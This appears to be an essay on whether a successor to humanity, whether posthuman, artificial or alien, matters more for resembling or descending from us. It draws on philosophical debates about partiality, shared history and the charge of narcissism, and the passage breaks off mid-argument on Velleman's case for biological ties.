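# Does a Successor Species' Value Depend on Its Likeness to Us? Partiality, Kinship and the Charge of Narcissism

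## What it means for a successor's value to depend on its likeness to us

Humanity's place may one day be occupied by its own descendants, changed beyond recognition, by artificial minds, or by creatures from elsewhere. Any of these would be a successor. Philosophers disagree about whether a successor would matter more, or matter at all, because it resembled us or came from us. This extends an older disagreement about whether people may favour their family, friends and compatriots over strangers. Here the favoured group is humanity, and some of the strangers do not exist yet.

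Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes two possible successors. In the optimistic story, robots and cyborgs spread through the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out. The robots remember their human forebears fondly, argue about politics, build monuments to great robots of the past, and make art that we would understand no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic story, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, including all human records. The machine is not conscious and has no art or philosophy.

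Anyone who had to choose between them would choose the robots. Part of the reason is the killing, which has nothing to do with likeness. Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens, conscious and more advanced than we are, on their way to wipe us out. He bets that even people relaxed about humanity's replacement would want to stop the fleet, and he puts this down to ordinary rights to life, liberty and property. So suppose that humanity dies out peacefully in both stories. The robots still look like the better heirs, and a person who says "because they are more like us" could mean any of these:

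1. The status claim: likeness gives a being moral status, which is a claim to be considered for its own sake, by anyone. The robots count and the paperclip machine does not.

2. The weight claim: likeness gives us reason to weight a being's good more heavily than the equal good of a being unlike us. The robots are our sort, so we may take their side.

3. The standard claim: likeness to our values is the standard by which we judge a successor's life good. The robots have art, politics and curiosity, and a galaxy of paperclips has nothing worth having.

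People often mix up these views. According to a press report that Alexander quotes, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk cheerfully agreed that he was pro-human. Musk might have meant that digital minds would not count, that they would count but he would favor humans anyway, or that their lives would be empty. Page would need a different reply to each of these claims.

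A person can hold any one of the claims and reject the other two. For example, someone can accept only the status claim by thinking that a being must have a mind built like a human one to have moral status, while holding that all such beings count equally, however closely they resemble her beyond that minimum, and that their lives go well when they are pleasant, whatever they value.

For the weight claim alone, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, supply a good case. A human person is trapped in one room of a burning building, and a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person is trapped in another. There is time to save one. They find it at least plausible that a rescuer may choose the human. That verdict does not lower the alien's status, and in a companion case, where the human is permanently unconscious, they hold that the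 rescuer must save the alien. A rescuer who explains the first choice by saying "she is like me" can grant that the alien counts fully and that its life is as good as hers. (Pugh and colleagues themselves would give a different explanation, which comes up below.)

Someone else may think that every creature able to suffer counts equally, yet still think that placid, contented beings without friendship or curiosity have a poor sort of life. She then holds only the standard claim. She might even rescue a human before one of them because she thinks the human has more to lose, but that wouldn't mean she gives the placid beings a lower status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* warns against this inference. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold that most animals lose much less by dying than an ordinary adult human does, and this difference could explain whom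 we save first even if the two had the same status.

A successor's value may depend on a feature it shares with us without depending on the likeness itself. If consciousness gives a being moral status, then every successor that counts will resemble us in being conscious, but only because we happen to be conscious too. One way to tell whether someone values the feature or the likeness is to ask whether a successor's music would be worth less if humans had never made any. Answering yes means valuing the music at least partly for its likeness to ours. Alexander's list of what he hopes to find in a successor (consciousness, distinct individuals, art, science, philosophy, curiosity) can be read either way.

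### Whose reason is it?

Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. Partiality means giving extra weight to some beings because of their connection to oneself. Almost everyone is impartial in some respects and partial in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial among the candidates and among her children, but partial to her children over other people's. In the same way, a person could weigh all living human beings equally and still be partial to humanity when considering who should succeed it.

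Most people accept some partiality, and would find a parent monstrous if she saw her child as one among millions. Partialists and impartialists disagree about its basis. Impartialists either reject such favouritism or derive it from impartial principles, for instance by arguing that children do better when each has a parent who puts that child first. Partialists think that some admirable favouritism has no impartial basis and needs none. Lange's *The Ethics of Partiality* also distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. A permission to prefer successors who resemble us would impose little on anyone, but a duty to prefer them is much harder to establish, because a person who fails in a duty of partiality normally wrongs the friend or child to whom she owed it, and it is unclear whom we would wrong by leaving the Earth to strangers.

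Behind this lies a distinction between two kinds of reason. Suppose Maria has reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. Perhaps all that counts is that it would make someone happy. Then phoning a stranger who would enjoy it as much would do equally well, and the reason is agent-neutral: everyone has it alike. Or perhaps it counts that the happy person would be her friend. Then the reason is agent-relative, because nobody can state it in full without referring back to Maria, and it may be no reason at all for the man next door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* contains the contrast in a form due to Thomas Nagel, as two principles that hold for any person p and any act A:

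- If doing A would make somebody happy, p has a reason to do A.
- If doing A would make a friend of p happy, p has a reason to do A.

The letter p turns up inside the "if" clause of the second principle only, and that makes it agent-relative.

When the "if" clause is about successors, "A will bring about a successor that makes music" gives a neutral reason, while "A will bring about a successor like p's own kind" gives a relative one. The second reason stays relative even if every living human shares it. This is easy to overlook because everyone who has discussed the matter so far is human, and a reason they all share can be mistaken for one that anyone, human or not, would have.

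These claims have different implications for an outsider, such as an intelligent Martian with no stake in the Earth. A child's moral status gives every moral agent, including the Martian, a reason not to kill the child, but the child's father has a further reason that the Martian lacks. If the status claim is true, the Martian too should care about a successor that resembles humans and may disregard one that does not. If only the weight claim is true, the Martian has no reason to favor a successor for resembling humans, and might properly hope for one that resembles Martians. What the standard claim implies for the Martian depends on how it is meant. Some who hold it think friendship and curiosity are good for any creature, while others mean only that humans have no values to judge by except their own.

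Defenders of the status claim must explain why likeness to human beings should bind the Martian, who is not human. If they answer that humans have some trait worth protecting wherever it occurs, then what matters is the trait, not likeness to humans. If they answer that beings who resemble humans are like *us*, then the Martian has no reason to protect them, and the argument supports partiality rather than a theory of moral status. McMahan presses the corresponding objection against philosophers who try to base moral status on special relationships. A defender can still consistently insist that likeness to humans matters for everyone, as a basic moral fact, but it is hard to see what reason anyone who was not human would have to accept this.

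That leaves the weight claim as the most likely form of a serious preference for our own kind. Critics call this claim narcissistic because, they say, valuing others for being like us is only a way of valuing ourselves. They can make this charge and still accept partiality towards friends and children.

### Likeness, lineage and shared history

So far "like us" has covered several connections that usually occur together. Likeness is similarity in traits, such as body, mind, culture or values. Lineage is connection by descent. Shared history is having lived, worked or suffered together. A brother normally has all three connections to his sister, so it is hard to tell which gives him reason to favour her.

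In families, likeness and kinship can occur separately. Rulli's *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child* examines eight reasons prospective parents have for wanting a child of their own genes. Physical resemblance and psychological similarity are among them, and the genetic connection itself is a separate reason. A couple could find the resemblance in an adopted child and not in a biological one.

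Likeness alone is a poor reason to care especially about someone. Lovett and Riedener (2025), in *Touching the Good*, point out that having the same number of hairs as a stranger, or the same skin colour, gives nobody a special reason to care about that stranger. They give descent more weight. A daughter a few hours old has had no time to build a history with her parents, but they should still care about her more than about old friends. Lovett and Riedener suggest that this is partly because the parents made her. Similarly, a mathematician has a tie to her own failed proof that she doesn't have to a colleague's, even if she understands the colleague's better.

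In *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History*, Brewer-Davis takes the case for shared history from Niko Kolodny. One traveller gets help along a road from many different people, and another gets the same help from a single companion. The first owes thanks to each helper and can then move on, but the second has an open-ended reason to care about the companion. The amount of help is equal, so the difference must come from having gone through it all with one person. Pugh and colleagues rest their weak partiality for humanity on something similar. They propose that the reason to favour the human in the burning building is the biological and cultural history in which humans together developed the capacities that make them persons, rather than species membership as such.

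None of this quite shows that likeness is irrelevant. Having the same number of hairs or the same skin colour is a trivial resemblance, but sharing a sense of humour or a horror of cruelty with a stranger is more significant, and someone could reasonably think it makes a difference.

Likeness also differs from lineage in that it requires no connection in space or time. Marc Ereshefsky, in *Consilience Historicity and the Species Problem* (2019), explains the philosopher of biology David Hull's distinction between kinds and individuals. Copper is a kind, so anything with the right properties is copper, whether it exists on Earth now or on a distant planet a million years from now. The parts of an individual, such as the dog Lassie, have to be physically connected to one another. Hull classed species as individuals. If he was right, creatures on another planet could match us trait for trait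 and still not be human.

### Four successors

Crossing likeness with lineage gives four possible successors:

| | Descended from us | Not descended from us |
|---|---|---|
| Like us | Biological humans of the far future | Aliens who evolved to resemble us |
| Unlike us | Posthumans, whom technology has altered radically | Aliens who have nothing much in common with us |

The informative comparison is between posthumans, who descend from us but are unlike us, and aliens who resemble us but don't descend from us. Comparing far-future humans with wholly alien aliens reveals little, because they differ in both lineage and likeness. Suppose the Earth must go either to the posthumans or to the aliens who resemble us, and that the two populations are equally large and equally happy. Someone who picks the posthumans is giving weight to lineage. Someone who picks the aliens may be giving weight to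 likeness, or may simply think that the aliens live better, which is the standard claim. We can separate these two explanations by considering what a Martian bystander ought to choose. If the Martian ought to pick the same aliens, the reason is neutral and concerns how good their lives are. If only humans have reason to pick them, the reason is partiality.

Shared history has no row or column because it can be present in any of the four cases. Nobody alive today has lived or worked with the humans of the far future, though overlapping generations would connect them to us. Aliens of either sort could settle near us and, after a thousand years of shared work and disasters, have more history with us than our own remote descendants do.

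An artificial mind that human engineers built and trained on human writing has no agreed place in the grid. Whether it descends from us depends on what descent is. It has no biological parents, but if descent matters because parents make their children, as Lovett and Riedener suspect, then making a mind might create a similar tie. It is also unclear who would have that tie. The engineers have the clearest claim. Everyone else contributed, at most, some of the writing, and Lovett and Riedener deny that merely causing something is enough. In their example, a woman crashes her car, two strangers who stop to give first aid fall in love, and their child grows up to paint beautiful pictures. The pictures would not exist without the woman, but she has no special connection with them. A person whose old letters ended up in the training text might be in her position, or might be more like a poet whose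 talent shows in the poem.

Likeness is also hard to settle. A machine that learned from human writing may talk as we do and use our concepts, but have no body or childhood. Alexander observed in 2024 that existing systems had nothing resembling the brain waves that accompany human consciousness, and that many copies of one model working together might be closer to a hive mind than to a nation. People already work alongside such systems and are building some shared history with them, but Lange lists as an open question whether relationships with them could justify partiality at all. The same machine could go into any of the four cells, depending on how these questions are answered. Anyone who calls artificial minds our children or strangers has already assumed an answer to whether making something is a form of descent.

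## Godwin's fire: when may we favour our own?

William Godwin, the founder of philosophical anarchism, made the best-known attack on partiality in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He imagined a fire in the palace of François Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai. Fénelon and his chambermaid are inside, and a rescuer has time to save only one of them. When the fire breaks out, Fénelon is conceiving *Telemachus*, his satire on Louis XIV's rule, which was published in 1699.

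Godwin gives two reasons for saving the archbishop. Fénelon has higher faculties, so he is capable of a finer happiness than the chambermaid, much as a human being is than a beast. He is also about to write a book that will cure thousands of readers of some error or vice, and those readers will go on to improve other people. Godwin thinks the chambermaid herself ought to see this and choose to die. He insists that the answer stays the same even if she is the rescuer's wife, mother or benefactor, and asks what magic there is in the pronoun "my" to overturn the truth. A man's mother may be foolish, malicious or dishonest, and if so, Godwin thinks it makes no difference that she is his.

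One reply is that the rescuer owes his mother something, since she bore him and fed him when he was helpless. Godwin answers that a kindness deserves a return because it is evidence of a good disposition, and that the disposition is equally good whoever received the kindness. So she deserves no more for having helped the rescuer than for having helped someone else. He also argues that if two men each prefer their own benefactor, they cannot both be right, because neither benefactor can be both better and worse than the other.

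This last step is the weakest. It works only if preferring someone means judging her to be the better person. If the reasons are agent-relative, two sons can each have a special reason to save their own mother without contradicting each other. Godwin saw this possibility but rejected it, because gratitude as he defined it would make something true for one man which could not be true for another "and is not true in itself". That objection assumes that every reason must hold for everyone alike, which the partialist denies, and Godwin gives no separate argument for it.

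Godwin also suspected that favouritism is a kind of factual mistake, and complained of treating a man as if he had ten times his real worth. A few years earlier the minister Richard Price, in *Discourse on the Love of Our Country*, had warned that people tend to overvalue their friends, their country and anything else related to them. No doubt they do, but a woman can run into a fire for her brother without holding any opinion about his merits. She gives his life extra weight, and she need not believe anything false to do so. The weight claim about successors likewise need not involve any false belief.

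The fire is also a lopsided test, because thousands of readers stand to gain from Fénelon's survival. A daughter who lets her mother burn for their sake concedes only that her tie to her mother counts for less than thousands of improved lives. To find out whether that tie counts for anything, we need two people whose rescue would do about equal good. Godwin barely considers that case. When discussing rival claims on a rich man's money, he remarks that two people will hardly ever be exactly equal in fitness.

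### Godwin's second thoughts

Godwin revised the book twice before the end of the decade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) notes that the mother in the fire became a father, and the later wording, which appears in Ethics of Suicide's *William Godwin*, replaces the chambermaid with a valet. "Everlasting truth" became "impartial truth". Godwin also added an imaginary judge, an impartial spectator "of an angelic nature" who looks down on us from a height, free of our prejudices. He softened the passage on gratitude to say that a man will often have to prefer his own benefactor, because he has better evidence of that person's worth than of anyone else's. This fits awkwardly with a nearby passage that Godwin kept, where he says the same gap in our evidence can excuse a wrong preference but never make it right.

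Godwin's larger change of mind concerned feeling. In 1797 he married the writer Mary Wollstonecraft, who died that September after giving birth to their daughter. By 1800 he listed the "unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the three main errors of his book, and he credited David Hume's *Treatise* with correcting it. In the same year the clergyman Samuel Parr attacked him in a sermon. Godwin's reply of 1801, which the Anarchy Archives reproduce, separates the motive of an action, the feeling that moves a person to act, from the criterion of its virtue, which for Godwin was still its effect on the general happiness. In 1793 he had thought a good man would usually look after his own family out of concern for the general good, but now he thought the man should do it out of ordinary affection.

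Godwin never gave up the fire example, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regretted only that he had not used the stronger case of Brutus, the Roman who had his own sons executed. He accepted that affection could guide people in ordinary life, but still held that the rescuer must leave his father in the burning palace.

### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, gave impartiality a firmer basis than Godwin's, one that does not need archbishops to rank above chambermaids. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

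1. A person's good on the whole consists of goods at different times, and a good next year is worth no less merely because it comes later.
2. We can add up the goods of different individuals in the same way, to form the idea of a universal good.
3. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's, unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other.
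4. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, as far as he can attain it, and not merely at some part of it.
5. So each of us ought to care about any other individual's good as much as his own, except where it is smaller, or where he knows less about it or can do less to bring it about.

The third step, the axiom, leaves open whose good counts towards the total. Like Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, Sidgwick included every being capable of pleasure and pain, so a successor's happiness would count in full whatever the successor was like. Its likeness to us could matter only as evidence, for example by helping us judge how happy it was.

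A partialist can accept the axiom and stop at the fourth step. She can agree that her brother matters no more than anyone else from the point of view of the universe, and deny that she must always act from that point of view. Sidgwick himself conceded that he could not argue with an egoist who pursued his own happiness without claiming that it was good from the universe's point of view. He ended the book without reconciling rational egoism with universal benevolence. If an egoist can decline the fourth step without being irrational, it is hard to see why a devoted sister cannot.

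John Cottingham's 1997 address *The ethical credentials of partiality* attacks the axiom itself. Cottingham invents Gerard, a football hooligan with no talents, whose ambition is to get drunk each evening and, if he can, kick in some heads. He asks why a detached spectator should think anything of value is lost if Gerard walks under a bus. He sees a dilemma for the impartialist. From far enough away, nothing may seem to matter much. If some things do matter, the spectator will probably rank people by their gifts and might decide to enslave or eliminate people like Gerard. Cottingham cites Godwin's ranking of the archbishop above the chambermaid as an example of where impartiality can lead.

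That criticism is a stronger objection to Godwin than to Sidgwick, whose axiom gives equal weight to equal amounts of good and so counts Gerard's pains as much as a pianist's. But Cottingham is right that impartiality alone doesn't protect Gerard if everyone else would gain more from his removal than he would lose. It wouldn't protect humanity either. If a successor's faculties were far above ours, Godwin's first ground would imply that we ought to give way to it as willingly as he thought the chambermaid should give way to Fénelon.

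### Family loyalty as a habit that serves everyone

Impartialists seldom propose to abolish the family. In his reply to Parr, Godwin argues that a man who asks how to give the most pleasure with each small portion of his time will spend most of them on the people nearby, because he sees them every day and can do little for anyone else in a spare quarter of an hour. Godwin adds that family affection keeps the mind active and makes a man readier to help strangers. Even in 1793 he had allowed a limited version of this defence, saying that it might be sensible for each needy person to have someone in particular to turn to as long as the relief of need depends on private individuals. Sidgwick argued similarly that most of us have the knowledge and power to do much good to only a few people.

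This defence of partiality is indirect, because it treats partiality as a good habit only so far as people are better off when they have it. The defence depends on nearness, knowledge and frequent opportunity, none of which is likeness. Likeness brings some knowledge, since we can often guess what people similar to us would enjoy. So someone planning for the distant future might do better by beings like us than by creatures whose needs she could not imagine. That would be a reason for caution in planning for the strange creatures, but their happiness would still be worth as much.

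Many people feel that the defence gets family love wrong even if its conclusions are acceptable. Bernard Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, objects that Sidgwick's theory splits a person into one part that has the loves and loyalties that make him who he is, and another that stands back and justifies them by their usefulness. A father would find it hard to see his love for his daughter as a device for raising the general happiness while he is loving her. The theorist may then have to hope that most people keep their loyalties and never learn the theory.

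Williams made a more famous version of the complaint in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976). A man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. A moral theorist might want to establish that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams replies that a man who also has to think this has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his motive, fully spelled out, would be simply that she was his wife.

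Impartialists can answer part of this with Godwin's distinction between motive and criterion. The husband acts only from love in the emergency, and at a calmer time he judges that the world is happier with such husbands in it. Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a similar man, who loves his wife and does not calculate, but would change his way of life if he came to think that it did more harm than good. If the wife objects only to what her husband thinks during the emergency, Railton's answer should satisfy her. But she may also object that his devotion is conditional on its being good for the world, which Railton's husband cannot deny.

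The same case is a useful test of whether likeness is a reason to favour someone. If he were asked why he saved her, "She's my wife" would be a complete answer, but if he said "She's very like me", most people would want to hear more.

### Counting one's own concerns M times over

Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Under his "agent-centred prerogative", everyone may give their own concerns up to M times their impartial weight, where M is some fixed number greater than one. A person may choose an act that is not the best available so long as

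loss to others ≤ M × loss to the agent.

The loss to others is their net loss if the agent does as he prefers, and the loss to the agent is what he would lose by doing the best act instead. If M is 1, the agent must always do what is best overall, and as M grows he has more freedom to do as he prefers.

Pugh and colleagues use a case that suits the formula. Your brother is drowning on the right side of a pier and two strangers are drowning on the left, and you have time to save only one side. Suppose that each of them would lose 40 units of good by dying, and that your brother's death would cost you a further 15 units in grief and companionship. If you save him, the strangers lose 80 and he gains 40, so the others lose 40 on balance. With M set at 3, the results are:

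| Strangers on the left | Loss to others if you save your brother | Your own loss, counted 3 times | May you save him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | Yes |
| 3 | 80 | 45 | No |

The prerogative is only a permission, so even in the second row you may still save the two strangers. Scheffler defends it by arguing that people naturally form their concerns from their own point of view, and do not care about things in proportion to their importance to the universe. He thinks a reasonable morality can make room for this. He does not say what M should be.

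*Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (Kagan 1984) identifies a serious gap in Scheffler's prerogative. If the prerogative lets you allow others to lose 40 to avoid losing 15 yourself, it would also seem to let you take 40 from them to gain 15. A man could then harm strangers for profit as long as the profit was large enough. To prevent this, the prerogative needs a separate rule against doing harm, and Scheffler's book had argued against such rules.

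Oddly, the arithmetic also counts the brother's life as 40, the same as a stranger's, and all the extra weight comes from what his death would do to *you*. A sister who felt little grief would have less permission to favour him. We could instead apply the multiplier to the brother's own good, but that would be a different theory of why he matters more. Saving him would then count as 120, which would beat two strangers and tie with three, regardless of her grief.

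Someone who hoped for successors that resembled us could also use Scheffler's permission, since the formula doesn't test whether a concern is worth having, but it would give her little help. Suppose that a population unlike us would be better off than its rival by a million units, and that the thought of it would disappoint her by 15 units. She could choose the rival only if M were more than 66,000. Other people might share her disappointment, but she may multiply only her own by M. The prerogative suits someone whose brother is drowning much better than someone choosing humanity's heirs.

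### Three grounds of partiality

Simon Keller's *Partiality* (2013) groups theories of why we may favour our own by whether they trace the reason to our projects, our relationships, or the individuals we favour.

According to the projects view, you have special reason to help your brother because his welfare is part of what you have built your life around. Williams thought that without some such commitments a person might have no reason to go on living, and he doubted that people could reasonably be required to give them up whenever doing so would produce more good overall. People can build their lives around almost anything, including the survival of beings who resemble them. Likeness would matter to such a person because she had made it her project, as a stamp collection might, and a neighbour without that project would not share her reason. The view also describes ordinary love badly because,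 as Keller objects, a person who helps a friend normally acts for the friend's sake, not for the sake of her own plans.

On the relationships view, your reason to favour your brother is the tie between you, which has value in itself. Supporters of this view have to say which ties qualify. In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny first argues that love is not a response to someone's qualities. If a man loved his wife for her wit and kindness, he ought to accept a replacement who was equally witty and kind, and to welcome one who was more so. The same objection applies to likeness. If likeness were our reason to care, a closer likeness would be a stronger reason, and a stranger who resembled a man more than his brother did would have a stronger claim on him.

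In *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?* (2010), Kolodny proposes that the reasons a relationship provides should "resonate" with the reasons provided by the episodes that make it up. A single act of help calls for thanks, and years of mutual help call for lasting concern. Years of injury would call for a different response. We can therefore assess a supposed tie by asking what has happened between the parties and what response those events deserve, but two people who are merely alike may have no shared history to assess.

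Thomas Hurka extends the idea to groups in *The Justification of National Partiality* (1997). In his view, partiality is fitting among people who have done good or suffered together. Retired members of a death squad don't have the sort of history that deserves loyalty, even if it is long and they feel warmly toward one another. Members of a nation can do good together on a large scale without ever meeting, through common institutions. Hurka's example is Canadians' creation of public health insurance. Such a history does not depend on likeness. The Swiss have long governed themselves together despite speaking several languages, and two peoples with nearly the same customs may have no shared history.

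Keller himself defends the individuals view, on which your reason to save your brother comes from his value, and he is worth saving for his own sake. This seems right about what a rescuer cares about, but strangers are worth saving for their own sakes too. Keller answers that the relationship is an enabling condition. It explains why your brother's value gives you a reason for special treatment, without being the thing you act for. A critic could reply that the relationship is still the whole source of that special reason, whatever Keller calls it, since it is the only difference between your brother and an equally valuable stranger.

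Likeness may plausibly be an enabling condition as well. In *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), David Velleman argues that everyone has the value to which love responds, but that we see it in only a few people, whose looks and manner somehow reach us. We may see it more easily in someone who laughs at the same jokes as we do. That would explain why we come to love her, but our limitations would also have made us overlook someone equally valuable. This would therefore be a poor argument for deliberately choosing successors that we found easy to like.

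Of these theories, only the projects view can treat likeness itself as a reason for partiality, because it counts whatever a person happens to care about. In the others, likeness only tends to accompany what matters, since people often befriend those who resemble them and grow more alike by living together. A shared accent may be a sign that two people grew up in the same valley, but an actor who had learned the accent would have no claim to special treatment from either of them.

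### Favouring one's own race or sex

The strongest challenge to partiality towards groups comes from a variant of the pier case. Pugh and colleagues replace the brother on the right with a stranger who shares your sex or race, which the two people on the left do not. Nobody thinks that this would justify saving him instead of the two. Yet if shared membership of a group were enough to justify partiality, it ought to count here.

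The usual reply is that partiality is justified only when the attachment is valuable. Cottingham's *Partiality, Favouritism and Morality* (1986), which Pugh and colleagues discuss, offers a test of value: a form of partiality is acceptable if all or most plausible blueprints for human flourishing would have to include it. Love of family and friends passes this test, but Cottingham argued that partiality to one's own race or sex fails, because the evidence suggests that people have more opportunity to flourish in societies that give it up.

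Pugh and colleagues point out that this makes the wrongness of racial favouritism depend on a fact that could have been otherwise. If some society did flourish more by practising it, Cottingham would apparently have to approve. They suggest two ways to strengthen the reply. One is to show that racist and sexist attitudes are incompatible with flourishing in any society. That may be true, but it would be easy to assume the conclusion by defining flourishing to exclude them. The other is to require, as Kolodny and Scheffler do, that partiality rest on a relationship that is valuable in itself, whatever it does for anyone's welfare. This is more promising, provided there is an independent account of which relationships have that value. Kolodny and Hurka try to supply one with their accounts of shared history.

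They give sensible answers about race, where the loyalty that seems admirable is based on shared struggle rather than skin colour. Two people who struggled against segregation together have a lifelong reason to look out for each other. A white campaigner who went to prison with them shares that history, but someone on another continent who has their skin colour and has never faced anything similar does not.

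Favouring people who resemble us can be wrong even when the resemblance has no history of oppression behind it. A defender of likeness might disagree, arguing that race and sex are special cases because of the cruelty and exclusion that have gone with favouring one's own. But suppose you and the person on the right of the pier are both left-handed. Left-handers have no history of oppressing others, and saving him instead of the two would still be indefensible. A deeper resemblance, such as a shared faith or a shared horror of cruelty, makes little difference. It would not justify leaving two people to drown unless they were themselves cruel, and then the objection would be to their cruelty, not their difference from you.

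If only one life were at stake on each side, you could save the left-hander on a whim, as you might toss a coin. With your brother, you would have a reason. But choosing the person of your own race *because* of his race would still be ugly, even though no extra life would be lost. It treats the other person's claim to rescue as weaker when nothing about him or your dealings with him makes it so.

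Even a valuable attachment has limits. Cottingham defends a "constrained partialism", using nepotism as his example. An entrepreneur who built up a family firm may make his nephew a director, but a judge may not decide a case in favour of her cousin, because the verdict is not hers to give away. Anyone with a say in what succeeds humanity would have to ask whether their position is more like the entrepreneur's or the judge's. If they hold the Earth's future in trust for others, family feeling would not be a good enough reason to give it to their own kind, and mere resemblance would be a much weaker one.

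## Friends and children who take after us: the charge of narcissism

Resemblance may be a poor reason for favouring anyone, but people enjoy it in their friends and children. In the Greek myth, Narcissus fell in love with a reflection in a pool without at first knowing it was his own. Critics who accuse us of narcissism think we do something similar when we love people for being like us. Philosophers have debated this charge most closely in relation to friendship and the wish for a genetically related child.

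### The friend as another self

In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle lists the marks by which people commonly recognise a friend. A friend wishes you well, does you good, and wants you to exist and live, all for your sake. He also spends time with you, chooses the same things, and shares your joys and sorrows. Aristotle argues that a decent person has all these attitudes towards himself, and has them towards his friend because the friend is "another self". He had already said much the same of children, who are other selves to their parents because they came from their parents and now exist separately.

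For Aristotle, the best friendship is between two good people who are alike in virtue. (He seems to have thought that only men could have it, as *Mothering and the Sacrifice of Self* points out.) The *Magna Moralia*, which may not be his, compares such a friend to a mirror, because we look in a mirror to see our own face and at a friend to know ourselves. One might therefore suspect that a man who loves his friend as another self only loves a flattering image of himself.

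Jennifer Whiting developed a related worry in "Impersonal Friends" (1991). She criticized an interpretation of Aristotle, defended by Terence Irwin and David Brink, on which friendship makes the friend's interests an extension of one's own. She called this attitude colonial. Whiting's *Love and Identification with the Beloved* (2025) starts from the observation that most people want to be loved for features they have in their own right. Someone who values me as an extension of himself values me for my relation to him instead. He may work hard for my good, but only because he counts it as part of his own.

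Whiting later criticizes Harry Frankfurt, who holds that loving someone necessarily involves taking her interests as one's own. Frankfurt considers self-love the purest love and parents' love for their children nearly as pure, partly because a child begins inside its parents' bodies. In discussing Agamemnon's sacrifice of his daughter Iphigenia for the sake of his army, Frankfurt says the conflict destroyed Agamemnon because it forced him to betray part of himself. It is odd to focus first on the harm to Agamemnon when Iphigenia was the one killed. Whiting observes that Aristotle took mothers as his model of caring about another person for that person's sake, including mothers who give up their children for others to raise. Such a mother is content to see the child do well, even if the child never knows her.

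Whiting herself holds that the best friendship responds to the friend's character. A decent person values good character wherever she finds it, and she should love herself on the same grounds. So love of others is the model for self-love, not the reverse. Two friends of this kind will be alike because both are good, but they love each other for their goodness, not for their likeness.

In *First, Second, and Other Selves*, a review of Whiting's collected essays for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brink objects that her account of friendship would give me reason to "trade up" to a more virtuous stranger. Kolodny made the same objection to the idea of loving a wife for her wit and kindness. Whiting answers that, in practice, we know our friends better and can do more to help them. Brink doubts that this is enough, for much the same reason that people doubted Sidgwick's similar defence of family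 loyalty. Whiting also allows that the history of a friendship can help to justify continuing it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friendship* objects that she says little about how this fits with the rest of her account.

### Brink's defence of extended self-concern

Brink (1997), in *Self-Love and Altruism*, defends the view that Whiting calls colonial. With an example that he uses in the later review, his argument goes roughly like this:

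1. A later person is the same person as me if her memories, beliefs, intentions and so on continue mine, and nobody else's do.
2. Imagine that Tom's whole psychology passes to two people, Dick and Harry. Tom cannot be identical with both of them, so strictly speaking he does not survive. But his interests seem to carry on in both lives.
3. So psychological continuity can extend a person's interests even where it does not extend her life.
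4. Friends who talk, plan and live together shape each other's minds. There is some continuity between them too, and it differs only in degree from the continuity within a single life.
5. A friend's good is therefore, to some degree, part of one's own good.

To the colonial objection, Brink replies that we should distinguish caring about someone as a means from caring about her as a part. It would be objectionable to value a friend only as a useful tool. But a woman of thirty who looks after her health for the sake of her life at seventy isn't using her older self, even though her concern is self-concern. Brink cannot see what is morally wrong with caring about a friend in the same way. (Dan Hendrycks has recently built a formula for our concern about distant descendants on a similar idea.)

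This reply shows that extended self-concern need not be exploitative. It is less successful against the complaint that I love my friend for the wrong reason, because her good still has to become mine before it moves me. In his review, Brink himself suggests a compromise. Two friends' shared history could justify a special concern for each other that is not a form of self-interest. He compares this to the philosopher C. D. Broad's self-referential altruism, the view that each of us has some reason to benefit anyone, but more urgent obligations to people with whom we have certain special relations. On Broad's view, those relations justify the extra concern by themselves.

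None of these theories bases love on likeness, not even Brink's original theory, which seems the most exposed to the charge of narcissism. A stranger might share all my opinions and my temper, but there is no continuity between us, because nothing in her mind came from mine. There may be a good deal of continuity between me and an old friend who has disagreed with me for thirty years. Brink makes the point about similarity explicitly when he discusses Aristotle's puzzle about whether we should wish for a friend to become a god. Aristotle thought we should not, since the friend would not survive the change. Brink agrees, but adds that we should certainly wish our friends to improve, even a great deal, and that caring about someone for his own sake requires neither that he resemble us nor that he stay as he is. *Aristotle on Other-Selfhood and Reciprocal Shaping* also defends Aristotle against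 the charge of narcissism, and connects being another self with the way friends shape each other.

### Wanting a child who takes after us

Likeness is usually a bonus in friendship, but many would-be parents actively seek it. Brake (2016) lists narcissism among the faults for which people can criticise an otherwise permissible life project, and notes that critics have attacked the project of having a genetically related child as narcissistic.

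The hope that humanity's successors will be recognisably human is, in one respect, less self-regarding than it looks. Baylis, in *Human Cloning*, contrasts ordinary reproduction, which recombines two people's genes and so perpetuates our kind, with cloning, which replicates ourselves. Someone with this hope is more like an ordinary parent than like a person who orders a clone. A critic might reply that "our kind" is only a larger self, but that would need an argument, since a woman's kind includes billions of strangers and some people she detests.

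The best-known case for the importance of biological ties is David Velleman's. Velleman (2005), in *Family History*, argues as follows:

1. Much of what I know about myself I cannot put into words. I know what I am like in the way that I know a face.
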